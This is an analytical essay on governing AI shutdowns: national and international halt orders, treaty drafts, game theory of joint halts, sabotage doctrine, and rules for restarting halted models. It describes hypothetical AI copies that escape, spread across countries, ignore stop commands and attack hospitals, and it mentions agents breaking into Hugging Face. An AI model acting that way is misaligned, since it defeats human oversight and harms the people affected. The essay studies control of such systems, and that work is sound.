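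The essay describes Europeans as angry and says allied governments have learned that Washington can cut off AI "unilaterally, with immediate global effect". It quotes no government, so it is weak evidence of official reactions. Some allied leaders want rules agreed in advance. In November 2026 Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

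Each use of this power may also make the next order less effective. If foreign customers switch to European or Chinese models, fewer of the systems they depend on will belong to companies that Washington can command. An order with a published reason and some notice to allies would probably drive away fewer customers.

A hosting state can also tell a company to disobey another state's shutdown order. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one American-owned company to deliver its equipment anyway, and a Dutch court made another honour its contract. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. If a country's hospitals relied on a model that another state had ordered shut down, it could order a local data centre operator to keep the model running, and the operator would have to break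 one government's law or the other's.

The worldwide order fails when a foreign developer runs its system outside the United States. If the misbehaving copies belonged to a Chinese company and ran in China, the US government could block access from the United States and warn possible victims, but it could not compel the company to stop them or disconnect the servers itself. CEPA points out that American export controls do not reach Chinese models at all.

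Washington has a little more influence if the Chinese company rents American chips in a third country. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers such rentals, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the administration also tightened scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. Congress planned to add provisions on cloud access to the annual defence bill, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. A data-centre owner who wants more American chips has a reason to cooperate, but a threat to withhold future chips is unlikely to get a server switched off overnight.

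The rule also strains relations with Chinese officials whose help Washington would need to stop an AI system inside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Orders from each hosting state

If each state issues its own order, none has to claim power over another's territory. In the 02:00 case, A, B and C would each order the cloud companies' local data centres to disconnect the copies. Like the orders in Alex Sobel's British amendment, these would not depend on the developer.

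Every state that hosts the AI has to carry out the shutdown. If each of ten host states has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 32 states, it is about 3%. For a 90% chance that all ten comply, each state would need about a 99% chance of complying.

States' decisions are not fully independent. A refusal by one large state might give others an excuse to refuse, while a convincing warning might persuade them all. Some halts don't need full compliance. For example, a halt on frontier training could succeed even if seven minor hosts ignored it. But if the aim is to stop AI copies that can spread, one refusal may be enough to defeat the halt.

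Ordinary legal cooperation would be far too slow to halt AI across several states. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Countries in the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point open day and night, which is closer to what a halt would require. But these contact points mainly help to preserve and collect evidence. To use them for a halt, each state would have to give someone there the authority to have servers disconnected.

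Police have already carried out something like a joint halt. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. They acted together because the operators could otherwise have moved to the remaining servers. The operation took about two years to prepare and all eight governments wanted it to succeed, yet Emotet was back by November. An AI halt involving rival states would have much less preparation and goodwill.

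### The decision as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each host a dangerous kind of AI. Each must decide whether to halt it without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| A continues | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Two rival states that host AI both do best if both halt it. If only one halts, it gets nothing, because it gives up the benefits of its own AI and still faces the danger from its rival's. The other gains an advantage but also remains in danger.

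Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will halt. If A halts, it can expect 10*q*. If A continues, it can expect 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which equals 4 + 3*q*. Halting is better when

10*q* > 4 + 3*q*, or *q* > 4/7, about 57%.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two stable outcomes. If each state trusts the other to halt, both halt. If each doubts the other, both continue, even though both would prefer a joint halt and neither wants to cheat.

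Now suppose that a state that continues alone gets 12. If *q* is the probability that the other state halts, the expected payoff from continuing becomes 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 8*q*. This is always more than 10*q*, the expected payoff from halting, so each state does better by continuing whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because even a state that is certain its rival will halt gets 12 by continuing and only 10 by halting.

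The states may therefore disagree mainly about what the lead is worth. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance will put the payoff from continuing alone above 10. One that expects the system to escape its builder's control may put the payoff close to zero. Evidence about whether developers can control their models would then help bring about a joint halt more than friendly diplomatic relations would.

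### Agreements, signals and checks

A promise to halt may carry no information, by reasoning the economist Robert Aumann set out in 1990. Even a state that means to continue would promise to halt, because its payoff is 7 if its rival halts and only 4 if its rival continues. A signal is more convincing if the sender gives something up to send it or if the other side can check it. For example, state A could disconnect a tenth of its servers in front of state B's inspectors and wait for B to do the same.

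Halting in steps reduces what a state loses if it halts alone, and so does a short halt that each side must renew. If such measures raise the payoff from halting alone from 0 to 2, in the game where continuing alone has a payoff of 7, the confidence each side needs that the other will halt falls from 57% to 40%.

Shared evidence can help more. If both states learn that the danger is worse than they thought, and the payoff when both continue drops from 4 to 1, each needs only 25% confidence that the other will halt. The evidence has to persuade both states, because a warning that only A believes makes A more willing to halt but doesn't make B more likely to follow.

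Verification can change the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Suppose continuing alone is worth 12, but inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a state that secretly continues in time for its rival to resume before either gains anything. If they catch it, both states get 4. On average, secretly continuing while the rival halts is then worth 8, and halting while the rival secretly continues is worth 2. Halting becomes worthwhile once a state is 50% confident that its rival will halt too. If the chance of early detection were 25% or less, halting would not be worthwhile even for a state that fully trusted its rival.

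An agreement could also make the orders conditional, so that one state's order takes effect only once somebody has confirmed another's. This removes the fear of halting first, but a state might still be tempted to restart in secret later, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the halt. Each state would also have to let foreigners see some of its most valuable computers, which governments may resist even when they want the halt.

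Conditional orders are a poor choice when a state must act within minutes. If copies of an AI are already spreading from A's servers, A should disconnect them without waiting for B, because A's own halt protects A whatever B does. The game above describes rivals holding back similar systems, and states can find it much easier to agree about an accident on one state's servers.

### The US–China incident channel

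The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House announced both commitments on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) also lists both. As announced, neither commitment requires either country to stop anything.

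Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the China-US AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade talks. They had held a first session by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Their leadership gives the dialogue access to senior people, but neither man runs the agency that would disconnect a data centre.

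VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects experts' views on what the channel still needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably appoint technical staff. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

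The lower threshold would be more useful for halting AI, because by the time a hospital has lost its computers, the copies responsible may have spread to a dozen other countries. But it would also produce more false alarms, and each government might worry about revealing its companies' weaknesses to a rival. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

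Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could matter a great deal in the game because they would make both states more likely to recognise the same danger.

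President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next AI dialogue.

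Beijing would have trouble telling from Trump's statements whether he would join a halt. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Xi has called more consistently for keeping AI under human control, but that doesn't commit him to halting Chinese models.

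The channel could still save hours in an accident. If the 02:00 copies had reached Chinese servers, the American government could pass on the servers' addresses and explain that nobody had sent the copies deliberately. Chinese officials would have to answer and then decide whether to believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

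A stronger version might borrow from a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and the weapon's owner had to make every effort to render it harmless. A similar AI agreement would require the state where a dangerous system was running to report it and try to stop it. That state's own officials would give the halt order, which might make the agreement acceptable to governments that reject international control.

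### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A state that can't persuade a rival to halt its AI system might try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, base a theory of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) on this possibility. Under this theory, no state attempts to dominate through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

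The measures escalate. A state might begin by spying on a rival's laboratory, then have an insider quietly corrupt a training run. It could then launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage and hard to defend.

Sabotage is not a halt order, since the target has no duty to comply, so a state that can carry it out is at most a de facto holder of shutdown power. The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Bombing a data centre would clearly be a use of force, and a cyberattack with similar physical effects probably would be too.

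In the game, the threat of sabotage makes continuing alone less attractive. In the version where continuing alone is worth 12, suppose a state that does so has a 50% chance of losing its project and ending up with nothing. Continuing alone is then worth 6 on average, and halting becomes worthwhile once a state is 50% confident that the other side will halt too. The threat serves the same purpose as inspections, but the states don't have to agree to it.

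That result leaves out escalation. A state that has lost its most valuable data centre may retaliate, and the two most likely opponents both have nuclear weapons. If sabotage carried even a 5% chance of a war in which each side lost 200 units, the expected loss of 10 units would cancel the whole value of a joint halt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce this risk by agreeing on what would provoke each response and by building data centres far from cities. Remote sites would mean fewer deaths in a strike, but they might also make states more willing to strike.

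Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a judgement of how close the rival is, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellite images can show buildings and cooling towers, but not whether the people inside have just found a much better training method. A state might therefore attack a harmless project and miss the dangerous one.

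The target can also misread events. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 processors in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Investigators could mistake covert sabotage for a failure like these, or an ordinary failure for sabotage. Suppose one serious failure in 50 is deliberate, and investigators report sabotage in 90% of the deliberate cases and 10% of the accidents. Their reports of sabotage would be right only about 16% of the time (0.018/0.116), so a government that retaliated on such a report would usually be punishing its rival for an accident.

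AI agents can also cause this mistake, since a victim may not know whose they are, as Hugging Face didn't at first. If similar agents got into a Chinese military network during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officers might reasonably suspect an American attack. The incident channel could help, provided the developer had noticed the intrusion and told Washington.

Military contacts between the United States and China have grown slowly. Officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished at the start of December, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

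Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will consider sabotage anyway if they believe a rival is about to lose control of something catastrophic, so it is safer to discuss the limits beforehand. That is a fair argument for discussing thresholds, but it gives less reason to rely on sabotage to halt AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A damaged AI project could also recover, perhaps in a more secret location, and a copy of the weights stored elsewhere would survive the attack.

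The most defensible case is much narrower. If copies from country A were attacking hospitals from servers in C, and C would not or could not stop them, A might disable those few servers remotely and tell C immediately. The United States already claims a right to use force against armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but many governments reject that doctrine, and applying it to software would stretch it further. A would also need to be sure it had the right servers, since a mistake could shut down one of C's own hospitals and look like the attack it was meant to stop.

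## Giving the decision to an international body

A state that disables servers in another country acts on its own judgement, and it may have misread the danger or want to weaken a rival. An international body could make the decision instead. How much that would help in an emergency depends on the powers states give the body.

### Advising, verifying, ordering and enforcing

An advisory body studies a danger and tells governments what it thinks. A verifying body can inspect a data centre and find out what its chips are doing, but can't close it. A body with ordering authority can issue a halt that states or companies are legally required to obey, and one with enforcement power can make them obey through means such as sanctions, troops or a remote switch. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would divide several of these functions among a council that makes political decisions,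 a commission that gives scientific advice, and an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance.

The only worldwide bodies for AI are advisory, and there is no international inspectorate. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel in 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is its co-chair, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The European Commission's recall power covers only the EU market.

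The UN Security Council already has broad powers, though they were not designed for AI. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order every member state to take measures such as cutting communications, and it can authorise force. It has discussed AI several times but has never used these powers to halt it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe. Its researchers' paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary.

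Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general appointed by the council, and either country could veto that body's decisions too. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and that no AI agreement would be viable without both countries.

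The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared and monitored sites. The largest cluster exempt from monitoring, 16 H100s, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

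The technical body would have three emergency powers:

- If monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, it could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe.
- If it could not verify that chips were free of forbidden work, their owner would have to switch them off.
- If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could change the training limits immediately. The change would last 30 days unless the council approved it for longer.

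The director-general could therefore act first and seek approval afterwards, but the draft does not make clear whether one country could veto an emergency change on the first day.

These powers would be of limited use in the 02:00 case. The copies are already trained, so an order to pause training would not stop them. The technical body might order the servers shut off because it couldn't tell what they were doing, but the United States or China could veto the order. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling trained models would require more invasive measures, which is one reason they want training to stop before anyone produces a dangerous model.

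Inspections have a similar weakness. A country would have to open a suspected secret site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. But the council could call for one only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. To watch each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum.

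*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a different structure. It appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors also work at MIRI. Its council would have 15 seats, five of them for the Security Council's permanent members, and a majority could approve an inspection. If members could not agree on a matter of substance within 24 hours, they would vote. No single country could block a decision, but six members could prevent a vote by staying away, because ten must be present.

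The commentary on that draft concedes that centralisation requires more trust, and that governments may not want to give an international organisation so much authority. The majority council could act against the United States and China, which might keep them out. They would be more likely to join the consensus council, but it could do little against either of them.

### Building the capability before the will exists

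MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee on 26 November 2025 that governments lacked the political will to halt frontier development (Canadian House of Commons, 2025; answer reproduced by openparliament.ca). He still wanted them to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits, in case that will emerged later. He added that having this capability would not mean shutting down all AI development.

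MIRI's own estimates support him. Moving the chips into monitored sites would take up to 120 days after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop controls built into chips that were secure enough to resist a competent state cheating secretly. If a disaster convinced every government tomorrow that a halt was necessary, they would still lack much of what they needed to carry it out and verify it. The spread of chips in the meantime would make the task harder.

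A government could misuse a shutdown capability, and developers might take more risks if they believed that someone could always stop them in time. These objections are better reasons to be careful about remote switches than to avoid preparing at all. A register of large data centres and a list of officials to call would cost little, be hard to abuse, and help with any of the halts considered so far.

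### "A Narrow Path" and the requests to the Security Council

ControlAI, which campaigns for shutdown powers, published a plan called "A Narrow Path" in 2024. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay about how such a treaty might fail, describes the plan's first phase, which includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Later phases would establish international coordination and then safe, transformative AI. The plan includes an international commission to oversee AI, a joint laboratory and a tribunal.

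ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" would prohibit some AI systems because of what they can do, such as improve other AIs or break out of their environment. MIRI's draft relies more on how much computing went into training. If the 02:00 copies really were escaping, they would break ControlAI's rule however little computing was used to train them. But an inspector can measure computing power before a model exists, while the model's abilities may become clear only afterwards.

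ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. ControlAI now lobbies individual countries, and in its *Campaign Statement* it asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence.

The AI executives who addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026 asked for much less. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for common testing standards, stronger verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, but Anthropic would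 still decide how much was necessary.

None of the requests in these press reports was for an international body that could suspend AI. Bengio's call for frontier AI licensing, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, came closest, because a licensing authority can withdraw a licence, but that authority could just as well be national. China's ambassador wanted emergency response mechanisms, which might mean anything from a telephone line to a joint shutdown.

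The United States opposed even a global regulator. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council is unlikely to create such a body while he is in office.

### How existing bodies would handle an emergency lasting hours

The table applies the voting rules of three existing bodies and MIRI's two drafts to the 02:00 case. For the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies, it uses hypothetical AI counterparts with the same rules.

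| Body | What it needs in order to act | Can the accused state block it alone? | Most it could achieve within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member | A binding order to states |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency | A majority of those voting | No, but it might veto action by the Security Council | A referral to the Security Council |
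| Executive Council of the chemical weapons organisation | Nothing, unless three quarters vote against an inspection | No | Inspectors on their way |
| MIRI's two-country council | Consensus | Yes, if it is the United States or China | Chips switched off, if neither country objects |
| The 15-seat council | A majority | No | A pause in training; a disputed council decision would take longer |

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) allow it. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw. But in February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine a day after the invasion began. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on binding measures.

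The UN Security Council might order a same-day halt to copies of an AI system running in Brazil, but it could halt copies running in the United States or China only with that government's consent, because both countries hold a veto. A government willing to consent could order the halt itself. The Council's order would also be addressed to states, so each government would still have to make its own companies comply.

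The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. No country on its 35-member board has a veto, but the board's strongest response to a violation is to report the state to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Referral can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the board did not refer Iran to the Council until February 2006. Much of that time went on diplomacy and gathering evidence. A similar board could vote sooner in a clear AI emergency, but it could still only refer the matter to the Council.

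The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder to stop an inspection than to start one. A single member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. However, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

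The same voting rule could apply to halts, so that one state's request took effect unless three quarters of a council objected. The accused state could not block the halt, and members who did not vote in time, for example because they were asleep, would count in favour of stopping. But any government could then try to shut down a rival's AI on a pretext. On a 41-seat council where the two states involved could not vote, it might need only nine other members to stay silent. The rule would be reasonable for disconnecting a few named servers, but far too permissive for a society-wide halt.

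### The argument for international authority, and the objections

The argument that an international body should make the decision has three premises: AI that escapes can harm people in any country, each government is biased when it judges its own companies or those of its rivals, and rivals are more willing to halt when the same rule binds them all.

Bengio told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone. He is right about AI copies that spread. A danger that crosses borders calls for coordinated action, but coordination doesn't always require a common decision-maker. Collective decisions can also be slow. In the 02:00 case, A, B and C could disconnect their own servers while an international council was still trying to reach its members. An international body should therefore be able to order halts that national governments won't, but it shouldn't be the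 only authority allowed to order one.

The June 2026 order is some evidence of government bias, since the US government restricted a company it had quarrelled with and left comparable models alone. An international council would not remove this bias, because its members are governments too. If the state at fault has a veto, the council cannot be more impartial than that state.

Barring the accused state from voting would help, and so would letting technical staff decide whether there is an emergency. But powerful states can pressure staff too. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

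A shared rule can reassure rivals, as in the coordination game between two states that host AI, but only if they expect each other to obey it. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and UN sanctions did not stop it from building weapons. MIRI's draft agreement would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a country determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse.

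Under MIRI's proposal, members could respond to such a refusal with "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the equipment. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. These rules are better than none, but only states strong enough to attack could enforce the agreement this way, and enforcing it against the United States or China could mean war.

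A body that could easily enforce its orders would pose a different danger. MIRI's draft allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. Two governments could then shut off most of the world's AI computing. They could also agree between themselves to amend the agreement for everyone. Britain or India might be invited to join the debate but would have no vote.

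Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these controls. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Otherwise, the agreement would concentrate power now to prevent a danger that may never arise. It would be safer to leave the switches with each hosting state and give the international body only the authority to order their use, although a state could then refuse the order.

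### Agreeing beforehand to halt

States could avoid an emergency vote by giving advance consent, which means agreeing in a treaty to halt AI whenever a named body makes a defined finding. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" of this kind. States would pause AI when government AI safety institutes determined that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable, as explained in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*

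*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests letting a developer continue if it shows a regulator that the risk of losing control of its model is below a numerical limit. Its example is 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which it presents as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. No developer could prove this from experience, because 95% confidence would require about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control (3 ÷ 0.00002). The institutes would have to rely on expert judgement, and American and Chinese experts might disagree widely.

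A finding about an observable event would be a better trigger in an emergency. For example, a treaty could require states to disconnect a model's servers once institutes in two countries confirmed that copies were spreading without authorisation and ignoring stop commands. Governments would then wait for two technical checks instead of negotiating.

Oil-importing countries accepted a similar rule in the 1974 treaty that created the International Energy Agency. If the agency's staff find that the group's oil supplies have fallen at least 7%, members must reduce demand and share oil unless a large majority votes not to. In 1979 the Iranian revolution helped drive up oil prices, but the group's shortfall stayed below 7%, so the sharing system did not start. A precise threshold is difficult to manipulate, but an emergency that takes an unexpected form may not trigger it.

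Advance consent can even overcome a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid, and Iran rejected it. A state hosting an AI system could reject an international body's finding in the same way, and refusing for even a few hours might give copies of the system enough time to spread.

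Each state would also need a domestic law allowing an official to act on the finding. Without one, American officials might have to improvise from export law, as they did in June.

A mistaken finding by an international body could halt AI in dozens of countries at once. States might therefore agree beforehand to disconnect one identified model, but require a vote before halting AI in general.

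## Who decides when halted systems may restart

A mistaken halt can be reversed only if somebody has the authority to restart the systems and a reason to use it. Ordering a halt and ending one call for different kinds of judgement. An official ordering a halt may have to act within minutes on a suspicion. Whoever decides on the restart may have weeks and much better evidence, but may also face pressure from a growing number of people who want their service back.

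### Orders that expire and orders that last

A halt order can expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, or last until someone lifts it. The choice determines what happens if nobody acts, which is quite likely when officials disagree or fear blame. If the order expires, the systems are allowed to restart, so whoever wants the halt to continue has to make the case for it. If the order lasts until lifted, the developer has to persuade someone to end it.

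The June 2026 order against Anthropic was of the second kind. The company needed a licence "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

| Scheme | If nobody acts | Who can end the halt | What they must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | The halt continues | Commerce secretary | No published standard |
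| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | The halt continues | Homeland Security secretary or a federal appeals court | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill), provisional order | The halt ends after 45 days at most | Commerce secretary | For a longer halt, the secretary must justify a final order |
| California panel's report | The halt continues | State officials or a court | The imminent danger has passed |
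| Alex Sobel's amendment (UK) | The halt continues | Not stated | The operator has reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that repairs its model on the tenth day of a shutdown has missed the 48-hour deadline for requesting reconsideration. It could still write to the secretary, who would have no duty to answer. It could also go to court until the sixtieth day, but the judges would be reviewing an order that may have been sound when the secretary issued it. The developer's best argument would be that the bill allows only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, so an order becomes unlawful once the incident is over. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill on when an order ends.

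California's panel proposes that officials rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger has passed, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News report relaying Anadolu Agency. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. Switching a model off may remove the imminent danger at once, even if the model would misbehave again soon after restarting, so the standard for rescinding an order works only if officials consider what would happen with the model running.

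The British proposal handles this better. Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would require ministers to make rules on what must happen before a data centre can resume operations, including incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence. An operator that broke those rules would commit an offence, and ministers could then close the building. But the duty falls on the data-centre operator, who may not know how to repair a developer's model, and the proposal does not specify who would approve the restart. It would let the High Court vary or cancel ministers' requirements only after ministers had intervened over a suspected offence. An operator that obeyed immediately would have to rely on the ordinary law for challenging ministers.

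### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the June halt in two steps. On 26 June he wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that his list of partners included more than 100 American institutions. He also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos again but kept Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

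The order was in force for 18 days, but the public was without Fable for about 19, so accounts of how long the halt lasted differ slightly.

The technical change was a newly trained filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing models. The last promise covered future models too, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

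It is hard to tell how much the new filter influenced the decision to lift the order. Anthropic reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the filter can't have been the whole reason. Officials had told the company that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026), which also notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing weeks earlier. The Next Web cites other outlets' analysis that industry criticism and fear of foreign rivals may have put pressure on the government. Published criteria for restarting would have let outsiders tell these explanations apart.

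The settlement also left another halt easy to order. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and offers no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the detailed terms of the commitments remain secret. A conditional restart is reasonable when nobody is sure that a repair will hold, but in this case the company can't know exactly what would count as a breach.

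### Companies that decide for themselves

A company that pauses its own work also chooses when to resume. OpenAI ended its second pause after 11 days, and Anthropic resumed most of its suspended training after several weeks. Neither needed a regulator's permission, and each decided what counted as safe enough while every day of delay cost it money.

In an earlier case, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding its software store compromised, and within a week its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The company had fixed what it found without understanding what the agents were trying to do.

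This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to examine a restart after a serious incident, even if no official ordered the halt. It doesn't justify requiring permission to resume after every pause, because companies would then hesitate to pause at all. A duty to tell a regulator what went wrong and what has changed, a day or two before resuming, would discourage pauses much less. The regulator could then use its halt power if the explanation was poor.

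### What emergency law offers

Lawyers have long worried about governments that declare an emergency and never end it. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposed making emergency powers harder to extend each time. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

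In the 435-seat US House of Representatives, Ackerman's steps would require 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes if every member voted. A party with 259 seats could extend a halt once by itself but would then need votes from outside the party. After about six months, 88 members could end the halt by voting against another extension.

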